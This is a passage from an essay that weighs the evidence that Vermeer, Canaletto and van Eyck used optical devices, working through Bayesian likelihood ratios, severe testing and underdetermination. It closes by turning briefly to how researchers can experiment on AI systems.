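Counts of wider scholarly opinion differ even more. Stork and colleagues list nearly a dozen scientists or technologists, eight historians and two curators who had published work rejecting the thesis for the paintings in question. They knew of only one book review, by a professor of English, that found Hockney's evidence persuasive. Falco (2016) says in *Stork – Incorrect FAQ* that more than half of about 20 books and articles published by early 2008 supported the findings "partially or totally". His count of partial support could include a work that accepts optical aids in the seventeenth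 century but rejects the claim about van Eyck. Falco also cites invitations to lecture as evidence of acceptance, but a museum can invite a speaker because the idea is interesting.

The historians therefore rejected mainly the claim that painters directly traced projections before about 1550. Falco says that Dupré accepts the claims for later painters. But according to the sentence Falco quotes in support, the thesis opened up research into how optics changed in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. That is a much weaker claim than saying that any particular painter traced a projection.

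## The same inference for Vermeer, Canaletto and van Eyck's perspective

By 1600, books describing a camera obscura with a lens had been available for half a century. The lack of documents recording a painter's use of optics is therefore much weaker evidence against such use by Johannes Vermeer (1632–1675), who painted interiors in Delft, or Antonio Canaletto (1697–1768), who painted views of Venice, than by van Eyck. The argument about Vermeer still depends mostly on his paintings. Canaletto also left a sketchbook, and a camera with his name on it survives, so these can be used to partly check what people infer from pictures alone.

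The suspicion that Vermeer used a camera dates from the early days of photography. According to Times Higher Education's *Vermeer's viewfinder* (1996), the American engraver Joseph Pennell first hinted at it after noticing Vermeer's "photographic" perspective. In *Officer and Laughing Girl*, the officer's head is 1.5 times as large as the girl's, although they sit across the corner of one table. This is weak evidence of a camera. Size in a picture is inversely proportional to distance, so heads 1.2 m and 1.8 m from the viewpoint would have that ratio in any accurate picture, whatever method the painter used.

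### Steadman's room

Philip Steadman, who wrote that article and trained as an architect, found a much more specific clue by reversing the steps of perspective drawing to work out the shape of the rooms in Vermeer's interiors. A picture alone can't settle the scale, because a doll's house seen from close up looks like a real house seen from further away. So Steadman used objects whose real sizes he could find, including printed wall maps, chairs with carved lions' heads, and a virginal (a small keyboard instrument) from the Ruckers workshop. On WebExhibits he reports that, with a few anomalies, one scale fits ten of the pictures. The chairs come out within a centimetre or two of surviving ones, and the maps within a few per cent. The windows and floor tiles also match from picture to picture, so he concluded that all ten show the same room.

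Steadman then located each picture's viewpoint and drew straight lines from the edges of the visible scene, through the viewpoint, to the wall behind the painter. The lines mark out a rectangle on that wall, and for at least six pictures the rectangle is the size of Vermeer's canvas. A camera would explain the match, because if Vermeer put a lens at the viewpoint and worked in a closed booth against that wall, the projected image would fill the rectangle and he would need a canvas of that size to trace it.

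Ordinary perspective doesn't require any such match, because a painter who constructed it on paper could combine any viewpoint with any size of canvas. When a lens projects the scene onto the back wall, its position determines the size of the image. Suppose the room was 6.6 m long, as Steadman estimates, and the lens stood 1 m from the back wall. The far wall would be 5.6 m from the lens and the magnification there about 0.18, so a 3 m stretch of that wall would fill a canvas 54 cm wide. With the lens 1.5 m from the back wall, the same stretch would fill one 88 cm wide.

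The art historian Walter Liedtke suggested that the match might be due to chance. Paul Taylor of the Warburg Institute in London consulted the mathematician Tim Gowers, who put the odds against that at hundreds or perhaps thousands to one. The significance of this estimate depends on whether the six matches are separate coincidences. Steadman says that the viewpoints lie in the same general area of the room. If several canvases are also similar in size, one coincidence could produce several matches. A fair calculation would also include the other four pictures. The position of the back wall is in some doubt too, since *The Music Lesson* shows only a tiny fragment of it, reflected in a mirror. If that leaves room to adjust the wall's position, a small adjustment could improve all six matches at once. A review of Steadman's book in caa.reviews calls the sizes "nearly equal", a weaker claim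 than his.

The house no longer exists, but Ab Warffemius published a reconstruction of it in 2001. In *Steadman's first response to the Digital Vermeer House*, Steadman notes that the reconstructed studio has almost exactly the dimensions he had calculated. But there is a rival reconstruction, and this agreement is one of his main reasons for preferring Warffemius's, so it supports his calculations less than it first seems to.

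The best physical evidence for another method is the tiny holes at the central vanishing points of many of the pictures, which the conservator Jørgen Wadum and others have stressed. A painter could stick a pin there, tie a string to it, and use the string to mark every receding line. Steadman answers that a camera technique explains the holes just as easily. That seems overstated, because a projected image already contains the receding lines, and someone tracing them doesn't need their vanishing point. Vermeer might still have wanted it afterwards to straighten the traced lines. The pin and string don't explain the canvas sizes, so he may have used both methods.

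Steadman also points out that nobody has found perspective drawings by Vermeer, or construction lines beneath his paint. But a tracing made directly on the canvas should have left lines too. Vermeer could have traced on paper instead. That would also have made it easier to correct the image on the wall, which would have been upside down and mirror-reversed. Essential Vermeer's *The Limitations of the Camera Obscura as an Aid to Painting* notes that trained artists had efficient ways of reversing a tracing before transferring it to canvas.

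### Blur spots and Jenison's mirror

Some of Vermeer's foregrounds look out of focus. The carved lions' heads on the chair in *Girl with a Red Hat* are soft patches of paint, and the threads in *The Lacemaker* look like spilled liquid. He often painted highlights on shiny surfaces as small white or yellow circles, which is how a lens renders bright points that are out of focus. The eye refocuses on whatever it looks at, so a painter looking straight at the chair would rarely notice such circles.

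Essential Vermeer describes how Daniel Fink pointed a camera obscura at objects like those in the paintings and listed ten resemblances, which he thought characteristic of 26 pictures. The most useful is the "precise diminution" of the circles. A lens fixes how their size should change with depth, so measuring them, unlike noting a general softness, could contradict the optical account.

Even good measurements would not show that Vermeer traced anything. Arthur Wheelock, a curator at the National Gallery of Art in Washington, accepts that Vermeer used a camera but thinks it was only an incidental aid, and that he deliberately recreated the look of its image. Wheelock's view is close to the indirect influence claim, and the blur spots fit it as well as they fit tracing. The canvas sizes fit only tracing, so they matter more to Steadman's case.

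Tim Jenison, an American inventor who founded a computer graphics company, thought that tracing a projected image could not account for Vermeer's colours. He explains in Boing Boing (2014) that the projected light makes the wet paint look too dark and too colourful, so the painter has to keep turning on a light to see his work. Jenison instead fixed a small mirror above the canvas at 45 degrees. Looking down, he saw the reflected scene in the mirror and his own paint just beyond its edge. He adjusted the paint until the edge seemed to vanish, which meant that the colours matched, and then moved his head slightly to do the next patch.

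Jenison had no training as a painter. He rebuilt the room in *The Music Lesson*, ground his own lens, and spent four months painting a convincing copy. Like the other re-enactments, this shows only that Vermeer could have worked that way. Jenison found better evidence by accident. While painting the seahorse pattern on the virginal, he noticed that his lens was making him curve lines that should be straight. He then found a similar curve in a print of Vermeer's painting. A painter using a ruler would have had no reason to add one. However, Jenison already knew the painting closely from modelling all of it on a computer, and the curve would be stronger evidence if someone had first calculated how large it should be.

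Jenison's method is compatible with the sizes of Vermeer's canvases but, unlike Steadman's traced projection, doesn't predict them. With Jenison's small mirror, a copy is the same size as the projected image only if the image and the canvas are equally far from the mirror.

### Changes beneath Vermeer's paint

Wheelock's main argument against extensive tracing comes from X-rays, which show that Vermeer kept moving the edges of objects and painting over things. Wheelock also thought that Vermeer had invented the shadows in *The Music Lesson*, because direct sunlight would not cast them that way. Steadman built a scale model, lit it with diffused lamps to imitate north light, and found the shadows almost exactly where Vermeer had put them. This refutes Wheelock's claim about the shadows but not his argument from the X-rays.

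Newer imaging has revealed many more revisions. *New research on the Painter and his Art*, by Gabrieli, van Kooij and colleagues, reports scans of twelve Vermeers that mapped chemical elements and hidden layers of paint. The bare wall behind *The Milkmaid* originally had jugs hanging from a shelf. According to the Rijksmuseum (2025), Vermeer first painted the door in *The Little Street* closed, and the woman now sitting in the doorway is a mirrored copy of a figure he had placed at the entrance to the alley. *First Steps in Vermeer's Creative Process*, on research at the National Gallery of Art, describes unexpectedly free and spontaneous preparatory painting beneath *Woman Holding a Balance* and *A Lady Writing*.

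These findings rule out the idea that Vermeer copied one fixed image from start to finish, but Steadman never claimed that he did. Steadman imagines Vermeer going back and forth between the studio and the booth, rearranging the furniture and looking again. A painter who works like that can remove a shelf of jugs halfway through. The free sketching is harder to reconcile with a traced outline on the canvas. Researchers could test for tracing by comparing the lowest layers of the six pictures whose sizes match against the lowest layers of other Vermeer interiors. If he traced the six, their walls, windows and tables should have been in place from the start, even where he later changed the figures.

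Specialists still disagree about whether Vermeer used a camera obscura. Gregor Weber, a curator of the Rijksmuseum's 2023 Vermeer exhibition, supports the view that he did in his biography of the painter, a position The Art Newspaper (2025) calls controversial. Weber points to the strong interest in optics and light in the devotional books of the Jesuits, who had a mission next door to Vermeer's house. Vermeer could plausibly have learned about the camera from them, but this doesn't show that he used one.

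### Canaletto's sketchbook

In the 1730s, Canaletto filled a notebook with about 140 pages of sketches of Venetian buildings, which he used for finished pictures. The notebook is now in the Accademia in Venice. In *Canaletto’s Venetian Sketches and the Camera Obscura*, Steadman laid the sketches over photographs taken from the same spots and found most of the sketches extremely accurate.

The way the sketches run off the page is more revealing than their accuracy. Canaletto drew the church of San Simeone Piccolo in pieces on the front and back of one sheet. Another church was too tall for its page, so he drew half of the top of its nave on another page. Someone drawing by eye would normally make a building small enough to fit, whereas a camera fixes the size of the image. Canaletto's pages therefore show the kind of by-product that Hockney and Falco looked for in finished paintings. It is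 much easier to see in his working notes because he had no reason to tidy them up.

Even a camera with Canaletto's name on it doesn't show how he made a particular drawing. The Correr Museum in Venice has a small wooden box camera stamped "A. CANAL". The Spectator's *The truth about artists’ optical aids* (2026) says that the size of the camera limited the size of Canaletto's pages. But Steadman concluded that the box, although it may well have been Canaletto's, could not have produced these sketches, which needed a booth or tent large enough to work inside. Adam Azmy rebuilt a tent camera from a 1711 design, and he and Steadman made similar sketches with it without great difficulty.

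Canaletto then changed what he had drawn. In his painting of the Campo Santi Giovanni e Paolo, he raised the dome of the church, altered the heights of other buildings, turned the west front to face the viewer, and combined views from two positions. This supports Hockney and Falco's general point that a painter can trace some things and alter others. It also shows that a finished picture can be an unreliable guide to the method. Francesco Guardi painted the same square almost exactly as a photograph shows it. Steadman thinks Guardi used a camera too, but anyone judging by accuracy alone would have concluded that only Guardi did.

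Christopher Tyler argues that local errors of perspective count against tracing. His argument has the same problem, because he lists Canaletto among the artists who made such errors. If Canaletto did work from camera sketches, the errors can't rule out the use of a camera at an earlier stage. They are still good evidence against the exact tracing in the finished paint that Hockney and Falco's measurements of Lotto's carpet require.

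Accurate perspective can also come from sources other than a lens. Steadman argues in *Canaletto and the Camera Obscura* that Canaletto relied heavily on measured drawings of buildings by his colleague Antonio Visentini, a dependence that historians had missed. An accurate façade in a Canaletto may therefore come from Visentini's measurements rather than a view through a lens. *Annotating shadows, highlights and faces* (2018) analysed ten Canalettos and found that in eight of them the sizes of the figures also follow perspective very closely. People crossing a square don't stand still long enough to be traced, but a painter can get their sizes right without tracing, because on level ground a figure's height in the picture is proportional to how far its feet are below the horizon.

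The check is only partial, because Steadman infers the camera from features of the sketches and did most of this work himself. Still, he had working drawings, an instrument to examine and a city that has changed little. For van Eyck there is only the one portrait drawing, and the room and chandelier are lost.

Bernardo Bellotto, Canaletto's nephew, left some of the camera's effects uncorrected, according to The Spectator. In his view of the Liechtenstein Garden Palace in Vienna, a figure near the edge is monstrously large, which the article attributes to lens distortion. But flat pictures with a wide field of view stretch things near their edges even when the perspective is correct. The figure's size suggests that Bellotto followed a strict projection, which he could have got from a camera or from geometry.

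### Simon's four eyeholes

Gilles Simon, a computer scientist at the Université de Lorraine, inferred from van Eyck's perspective that the painter used a device that did not involve projected images. Simon specialises in finding vanishing points in photographs. Finding them in paintings has always been subjective. James Elkins complained on WebExhibits that when he drew the receding lines on a Memling still life himself, they converged much less neatly than Falco's. Elkins wanted scholars to number their lines and measure the area where they meet. Simon went further and had a computer estimate how likely the lines were to meet that way by chance.

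His method, known as *a contrario* detection, starts by assuming that the lines are random. In its general form, it calculates how many equally striking coincidences one would expect under that assumption:

expected coincidences = N × P(at least k of n random lines cross a given region)

Here N is the number of regions examined. Suppose a picture has 40 receding edges and a random line has a 5% chance of crossing any given small region. On average, two lines would cross it. The probability of ten or more crossing it is about 0.00002, so a search of 1,000 regions should find only about 0.02 such cases. A region with ten lines is therefore very unlikely to occur by chance. Simon adapted the method to paintings by allowing for uncertainty about the direction of each painted edge, which gave him a map of probable vanishing points.

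Simon (2021), in *Jan Van Eyck's Perspectival System Elucidated Through Computer Vision*, applied this to five paintings from 1432 to 1439. In the *Arnolfini Portrait* he found four vanishing points, evenly spaced along a slightly tilted vertical line. The picture divides into four horizontal strips, and the receding edges in each strip lead to one of the points. All five paintings have this "fishbone" pattern, with the line of points as the spine and the edges as the ribs. Simon did not find it in van Eyck's *Adoration of the Mystic Lamb*.

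Simon thinks the pattern "could only emerge" from a machine. In The Conversation, he describes a row of eyeholes in front of a pane of glass, probably a mirror. Van Eyck would have looked through one hole, drawn a strip of the scene on the glass in carbon ink, and moved to the next hole. Because the scene appears to shift between holes, he would have slid the glass until the new view joined the finished strip. Leonardo da Vinci sketched a simpler device with one eyehole about half a century after van Eyck died, so Simon's proposal is at least closer to a documented instrument than the projecting mirror is.

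Université de Lorraine's *Les secrets de la perspective chez Jan Van Eyck dévoilés* (2021) announced that the pattern refutes chance and proves that van Eyck had built the machine. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because Simon's test compares the painting with random lines, and nobody believes that van Eyck placed his lines at random. A painter who ruled the floorboards to one point, the furniture to a second and the ceiling beams to a third would easily pass the test. He would also produce horizontal strips, because floors are at the bottom of a picture and ceilings at the top. Tyler had already noticed that the floor and the architecture have different vanishing points in van Eyck's *Annunciation* from the Ghent Altarpiece. The even spacing is also easy to explain, since anyone with compasses can mark equal steps along a line.

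A painter might not have used vanishing points. Raynaud (2010), in *Geometrical and Arithmetical Methods in Early Medieval Perspective*, examined whether earlier painters had worked out their perspective by arithmetic. To rule out such methods, Simon would need to calculate the patterns they produce and show that van Eyck's perspective matches those patterns less closely than it matches the machine's.

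Simon does have one argument that goes beyond chance. In the *Madonna in the Church*, the vanishing points of the upper strip fit a choir gallery in the shape of half a regular decagon. He says nobody at the time knew how to place the vanishing point of a line running off at an angle, but someone drawing a real choir on glass would get it right automatically. This is his best evidence against the use of a ruler, unless he had several choir shapes to choose from when looking for a fit. WebExhibits' *Jan Van Eyck and the Northern Optical Movement of the early 1400s* gives a different reading of what appears to be the same picture. Tyler also found accurate but separate vanishing points in patches of the apse, but took them as evidence against an optical projection.

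Simon also argues that the eyeholes at the two ends of the row were as far apart horizontally as an adult man's pupils. This is a single match, which he noticed after reconstructing the room, and a reconstruction contains many distances that might have matched something.

Infrared images are a more serious difficulty. Carbon absorbs infrared light, so ink outlines transferred to the panel should be visible beneath the paint. Simon thinks van Eyck drew the chandelier in the *Arnolfini Portrait* with the machine, but Billinge and Campbell found that van Eyck added objects such as the chandelier and the dog late and without underdrawing. The transfer might have left too little carbon to see, but Simon would then need to explain why other underdrawing in the same picture is so clear.

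Simon has since written a book with Ludovic Balavoine on van Eyck, his brother Hubert and Rogier van der Weyden. In her HNA review, *Les Précurseurs Flamands*, the art historian Elsa Espin accepts their case that Flemish painters tried to organise space by central perspective earlier than historians had thought. She is more cautious about the rest, including a journey to Italy that Simon and Balavoine call nearly certain while admitting that no historical source records it. She says the book suggests that van Eyck may have used a *tavoletta*, a panel with a peephole like the one Brunelleschi made in Florence. She also notes that the Flemish pictures usually have two or three vanishing points, and thinks the painters may have been trying to match Italian results without knowing the Italian method.

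People have now inferred two different devices from the *Arnolfini Portrait*. Hockney and Falco's mirror projects an image onto the panel, whereas a painter using Simon's machine looks through a hole and draws on glass. Van Eyck could have owned both, but the two accounts conflict over the chandelier. Hockney and Falco say that he traced its arms from a single projection, and cite their regularity as evidence. Simon says in CNRS News' *Van Eyck was a precursor of augmented reality* (2021) that the chandelier straddles two strips, and cites its irregularity. Simon's account could be checked against measurements that critics have already made. If he is right, the parts of the chandelier above the join between the strips should agree with one another, as should the parts below it, and most of the error should lie between the two groups.

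## How far a picture can shift the odds on a hidden method

A concave mirror and a row of eyeholes would each explain some features of the *Arnolfini Portrait*, but that alone doesn't make it likely that the painter used either. The features also have to be less probable if he worked in some other way.

The philosopher Elliott Sober gives the example of hearing noises in an attic. If gremlins were bowling up there, we would expect to hear those noises, but nobody should conclude that there are gremlins. In statistics, the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. A hypothesis can have a high likelihood even when it is almost certainly false.

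Bayes' rule connects the two. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that, before anyone studies a certain picture, the odds that the painter traced part of it are 1 to 50. The picture turns out to be very precise, which is 1.5 times as probable if he traced as if he didn't. It also has a break in the perspective that a tracer would leave 60% of the time and any other painter only 2% of the time, so the break is 30 times as probable if he traced.

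| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of tracing | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| Precision | 1.5 | 1.5 to 50 | 3% |
| By-product | 30 | 45 to 50, or 9 to 10 | 47% |

Almost all of the shift in the odds comes from the break, and tracing is still slightly less likely than not. For a later painter such as Vermeer, someone might reasonably start from odds of 1 to 2 that he traced. The same evidence would then raise those odds to more than 22 to 1.

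In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) reproduces a widely used scale, based on one by Harold Jeffreys, that labels ratios between 1 and 3 "anecdotal" and those from 30 to 100 "very strong". As the example shows, evidence labelled "very strong" can still leave a hypothesis more likely false than true.

Precision gets a low ratio here because good painters can be precise without a mirror, and van Eyck may have been one of them. Stork and colleagues point to his *Portrait of a Man in a Turban* (1433), a highly realistic painting that many people believe is a self-portrait. Hockney accepts that nobody can trace a projection of himself. If the sitter is van Eyck, he could paint a lifelike face by other means within a year of the *Arnolfini Portrait*.

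Multiplying ratios is safe only if each new one allows for the evidence already counted. For example, a single flaw in the real carpet Lotto painted could have caused the changes in both the border and the octagon. Giving each change its own large ratio and multiplying them would count some of the same evidence twice.

### Adjustable settings

The 60% figure holds only if tracing predicts this particular break. Suppose instead that the painter could have put his lens in any of ten equally plausible places, each producing a different break. Only one of them produces the break in the picture, so the probability of that break under the tracing hypothesis falls from 60% to 6%. The ratio falls from 30 to 3, and the probability that the painter traced comes out at about 8%.

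Working out the best position from the picture and then calculating how well it fits can hide this loss. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard on the extreme case, a rival hypothesis "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did". A theory that van Eyck was bound to put every brushstroke where it is would make the painting certain. No theory involving a mirror can match that likelihood, but we learn nothing from it about how he worked.

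Stork and colleagues complain that Hockney and Falco's model has "many optical degrees of freedom". Falco and Graves add to these when they reply to Tyler on WebExhibits that Lotto could move and turn his lens as he liked. Still, a distance chosen to fit one measurement can be tested against another. If Hockney and Falco had chosen the distance to the carpet purely to match the first change in scale, it would have been about 166 cm. Their equations would then have predicted a second change of about 14%, close to the 13.3% they measured, although ordinary perspective also accounts for much of that change.

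The remedy is to determine the settings from something other than the picture. Steadman was able to check Canaletto's box camera this way, and found that it could not have produced the sketches.

Dates can be adjustable too. Hockney describes a sudden change in painting and illustrates it with pairs of earlier and later pictures. Stork and colleagues list the pairs' dates, which include 1423 and 1436, 1438 and 1553, and 1514 and 1560. A change that can fall anywhere within more than a century will coincide with almost any proposed cause, although painters may well have taken up a new method at different times.

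### Choosing passages after seeing them

A large painting contains many passages that someone could test, such as a carpet, a lute, a row of tiles or the folds of a sleeve. Suppose that a painter working by eye has a 5% chance of leaving a lens-like error in any one of them. If an investigator looks at 20 passages, the probability of finding at least one such error is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

This assumes the errors are independent. If some painters are consistently careless and others make no errors, the errors will be concentrated in fewer pictures, but an investigator who can also choose among 500 paintings will still find them.

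Mayo describes the same problem in medicine. After a trial shows no benefit from a treatment, the researcher searches the data by age, sex, employment and so on until he finds some group of treated patients who did better than the untreated ones. She compares this to the Texas marksman, who fires at a wall, draws a target around the tightest cluster of holes and takes the cluster as proof of his aim.

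Her remedy is a requirement she calls severity, under which evidence supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis has passed a test that it would probably have failed, or passed less well, if it were false. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) gives a weaker form, which states only that agreement does not count if the test would very probably have produced equally good agreement even if the hypothesis were false. An investigator who keeps looking until some part of a picture fits the use of a lens has given the lens hypothesis little chance to fail.

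Mayo argues that likelihood ratios, as people commonly use them, don't account for how many passages someone examined. A chosen passage has the same ratio whether it was the only one examined or the best of 20. One answer is to give such hypotheses a low starting probability. Mayo objects that the search makes the test worse without making the hypothesis any less believable.

Someone using Bayes' rule can meet much of this objection by including the search in the evidence. Suppose an investigator reports only that at least one of 20 passages contained a lens-like error. A painter working by eye would produce that result 64% of the time. Even if a tracer always produced it, the result would be only about 1.6 times as likely with tracing, however striking the chosen passage looks. But the calculation requires the number of passages the investigator examined and set aside, and a paper about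 one carpet doesn't include that number.

Severity also depends on how much is being claimed. Mayo gives the example of 100 water temperature readings with an average of 152°F and a standard error of 1 degree. If the true average were 150, about 98% of such samples would have a lower average than this one, so the readings are good evidence that the water is warmer than 150. They are poor evidence that it is warmer than 153, since a true average of 153 would produce a higher sample average 84% of the time. Similarly, the carpet may be good evidence that something changed about 16 cm into the pattern, but much poorer evidence that Lotto owned a lens with a focal length of 62.8 cm.

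A prediction made before the evidence turns up avoids the problem of selection. Falco has compared his and Hockney's theory to Luis and Walter Alvarez's claim that an impact from space killed the dinosaurs. Stork and colleagues answer that geologists later found the crater, which fitted the Alvarezes' theory unchanged. They contrast this with the pinpricks in van Eyck's drawing, which the projector theory couldn't explain, though Stork hadn't predicted them either.

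### Can anyone test a partly traced picture?

Stork and colleagues call the composite account "technically non-falsifiable" because Hockney and Falco can attribute every misfit to the painter's eye. Diatrope borrows the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's insult, "That's not even wrong."

A composite claim is testable if it includes how much the painter traced. Suppose a traced passage fits the optics 90% of the time and one painted by eye fits 30% of the time. If the claim is that the painter traced half the passages, without specifying which, any given passage should fit 60% of the time. Under the rival claim that he painted everything by eye, it should fit 30% of the time, so each fit has a likelihood ratio of 2. A misfit has a probability of 40% under the composite claim and 70% under the rival, a ratio of about 0.57.

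Suppose that three passages out of ten fit, as we would expect from a painter working entirely by eye. The combined ratio is 2³ × 0.57⁷, or about 0.16, so the evidence counts against the composite claim by roughly 6 to 1. Someone who credits the three fits to the mirror and leaves out the seven misfits will instead get a ratio of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, in favour of tracing, because each fit is three times as probable in a traced passage.

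The critics are therefore right that sorting passages after measuring them is dangerous, but wrong that a partly traced picture is untestable in principle. The less the painter supposedly traced, the weaker the test becomes. If he traced only one passage in ten, the same three fits and seven misfits give a ratio of about 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way.

The critics' own work shows that particular versions of the theory can fail. Diatrope says both that the theory is untestable and that independent scholars have proved its claims about particular passages wrong. Both can be true only if "the theory" means only that someone traced something in some painting. The claims about the complete chandelier and Campin's slats were specific enough to test, and the results counted against them.

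Stork and colleagues are similarly inconsistent about indirect influence. They say that no objective test could settle it, but they also offer what they consider strong evidence against it. A projection of a bowl of fruit in Hockney's book, made with a lens about 15 cm wide, is sharp over only about an inch of depth and blurred elsewhere. No painting from the fourteenth or fifteenth century looks like that. This is evidence against the idea that painters copied everything they saw in a projection, but a painter might have admired the colours and shading without wanting to copy the blur.

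Appeals to artistic judgement can be held to the standard that Sober sets for arguments that living things must have had a designer. Anyone can make the eye probable by assuming that the designer wanted an eye of exactly that kind, so Sober requires support for that assumption apart from the eye itself. By that standard, Canaletto's alterations are a good explanation for the misfits in his finished paintings, because his sketchbook shows the buildings unaltered. Nobody has a comparable sketch to show that van Eyck wanted one arm of the chandelier lower than the others.

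The philosopher Larry Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, discusses a cruder way of rescuing a claim. Someone says there are brick houses on Elm Street, finds there are none, and announces that "Elm Street" now means Oak Street. This keeps the wording but changes the claim. Reducing "the chandelier" to its arms also changes the claim, though it is more reasonable because the arms were always part of the chandelier.

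### The missing chandelier and carpet

The real objects in both main examples are lost. If van Eyck traced the whole chandelier, it must have been irregular, because the painted one is. The argument that Lotto used a lens depends on his carpet having been regular, because otherwise the changes in its pattern could have come from the weaving. The critics' arguments depend on a regular chandelier and an irregular carpet.

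Neither combination is contradictory, although this makes both sides look as if they chose whatever original suited them. Metal arms from one mould should match better than wool that children knotted by hand. The critics' combination is better supported because they have measurements on both points, from surviving chandeliers and from Laksono's 41 carpets.

However, Lüthy reported, in a passage that Diatrope quotes with approval, that the historians at Ghent found Falco's calculations inconclusive because carpets and handmade chandeliers were both so inaccurate. If that is right about chandeliers, it weakens both Falco's argument from the regular parts of the painted chandelier and Stork's argument from the irregular parts, which depends on the real arms having matched.

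Stork admits that an imperfect chandelier could explain the painting. He says that an infinite number of distorted chandeliers would each project exactly the image van Eyck painted. He therefore asks how inaccurate the metalwork would have to be, and finds that one trefoil ornament would have to be 10 cm out of place. This is a better question because its answer can be compared with real metalwork.

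The same approach works for the carpet. Take the break from the worked example, with its ratio of 30 for a regular carpet. Suppose that an irregular carpet would show such a break 10% of the time, whether the painter traced it or not. The ratio then depends on how likely the carpet was to be regular:

| Probability that the carpet was regular | Likelihood ratio for tracing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30 |
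| 90% | 20 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 1.6 |

Hockney and Falco's case therefore doesn't need certainty about the carpet. As Diatrope argues, finding even many symmetric carpets could not prove that Lotto's was symmetric, but it would make that more probable and so raise the ratio. If surviving carpets were no evidence about Lotto's, Laksono's asymmetric ones would be irrelevant too.

### The burden of proof

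In *Did early Renaissance painters trace optical projections?*, Stork (2005) puts the burden of proof on the theory's supporters because they want to revise the accepted account. He concludes that without compelling reasons to give up the traditional explanations, "we must reject the projection theory". Stork and colleagues compare putting the burden on skeptics to announcing that aliens painted the pictures and demanding that everyone else disprove it.

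Part of this is a low starting probability. Painters certainly used their eyes, rulers and compasses, while no document shows anyone using a projector in 1430. But a low probability needs a reason and a rough figure. Fifteenth-century Europe had concave mirrors and spectacle lenses, so the comparison with aliens makes the probability seem far lower than the evidence justifies. Evidence with a combined ratio of 45 would bring odds of 1 to 50 almost level, though it would make no practical difference to a theory about aliens.

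It is also easy to count the same reason twice. Someone who sets the odds at 1 to 50 because no documents survive can't lower them again for that reason after looking at the picture.

The burden of proof also includes how high the odds must be before anyone announces a result, which Bayes' rule doesn't set. According to Diatrope, Falco told television viewers that a jury of scientists would "convict OJ" on his and Hockney's evidence, referring to O. J. Simpson, the former American football star whom a jury acquitted of murder in 1995. A criminal conviction requires much more than an even chance. Reaching just 20 to 1 from starting odds of 1 to 50 would take a combined likelihood ratio of 1,000.

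Odds of 9 to 10 are therefore a good reason to reject a claim of proof, but not to conclude that the painter didn't trace. Stork's phrase "must reject" doesn't distinguish between the two, although he says elsewhere that he never disproved the theory. A textbook can reasonably keep the traditional account until the evidence is much stronger, but a researcher deciding whether to pay for new infrared images might find the same odds very interesting.

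Stork and colleagues sometimes say that the theory's supporters must show that no non-optical explanation can fit the evidence. Laudan explains that no theory could pass such a test, because indefinitely many incompatible theories would account for any finite set of observations. But he adds that this doesn't make them equally well supported or equally reasonable to believe. Stork and colleagues also give a more sensible standard, which is that tracing should be far more plausible than the traditional methods.

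### When a rival is only possible

Philosophers call a choice between theories underdetermined when the evidence doesn't settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of children who play violent video games and are aggressive in the playground. The games might make them aggressive, aggressive children might like such games, or something else, such as being bullied, might cause both.

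Hockney's observation that curved mirrors appear in Flemish pictures at about the same time as the new realism has the same weakness. Mirrors might have helped painters to be realistic, or painters already skilled at realism might have enjoyed the challenge of painting them. Stork and colleagues note that sculpture also became much more lifelike between the twelfth and fifteenth centuries, though sculptors did not trace projections. That makes a broader cause more likely, at least for part of the change in painting.

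Here the critics offer some evidence for the rival explanation, but elsewhere they sometimes show only that one exists. Stork writes that all the evidence consistent with projection is also consistent with other explanations. He may be right, but evidence is "consistent" with an explanation whenever its probability under that explanation isn't zero. The break in the worked example was consistent with both methods, yet it favoured one of them by 30 to 1.

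Stork and colleagues suggest an alternative to the camera lucida for Ingres's drawings. The artist A. S. Hartrick described how his teacher in Paris, Fernand Cormon, sketched a figure in a few bold lines, laid tracing paper over the sketch, and worked out the exact contours on the clean sheet. This could produce the unhesitating lines that struck Hockney, because the artist would already have roughly worked out the figure on the sheet below. Stork and colleagues don't claim that Ingres worked this way, and Cormon was only in his early twenties when Ingres died.

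How much this possibility weakens the case for a camera lucida depends on how many artists used the rival method. Suppose that clean lines of this kind appear in 60% of drawings made with a camera lucida, 60% of those made with Cormon's method, and 2% of those made directly by eye. If no one used Cormon's method, clean lines would be 30 times as likely in a drawing made with a camera lucida as in one made without. If one in ten artists without a camera lucida used tracing paper as Cormon's method requires, clean lines would appear in about 8% of their drawings, and the ratio would fall to about 8. If only one in a thousand did, the ratio would be about 29, and the rival method would hardly matter.

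A rival method therefore needs some evidence that people used it. Hartrick's account provides a little, though for a later generation. The pinpricks provide more for the reducing compass.

Comparing only two methods can also exaggerate the evidence for either. In Mayo's example, one white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it gives an infinite likelihood ratio in favour of the claim that 90% of swans are white. But it is almost no evidence that the figure is 90% rather than 30%. Similarly, evidence that van Eyck didn't paint entirely by eye would favour a mirror over an unaided eye, but it might favour Simon's pane of glass or a ruler just as much.

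Underdetermination needn't be permanent. The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki gives the example of Newton, who thought light consisted of projectiles, and Huygens, who thought it was a wave. New evidence eventually settled their dispute. For early painting, the most useful discovery might be evidence about a workshop rather than about a particular picture. A bill from the 1430s for a concave mirror with a focal length of half a metre, found among a painter's workshop papers, would raise the starting odds that the workshop used a mirror for each picture it produced.

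## AI systems that behave alike and compute differently

While the painters were alive, someone could have collected much of the evidence now missing from the dispute about them. A visitor to van Eyck's studio could have bent one arm of the chandelier and checked whether the bend appeared in his next picture of it. Such experiments are routine with an AI system. An investigator can run the system a thousand times on a chosen input, then change one detail of the input and run it again.

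Researchers studying a small neural network can also train hundreds more like it and count how many arrive at a particular procedure. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and training sets the strength of the connections. By contrast, nobody knows how often a painter working by eye would leave a break like the one in Lotto's carpet, so that break can't be given a reliable likelihood ratio.

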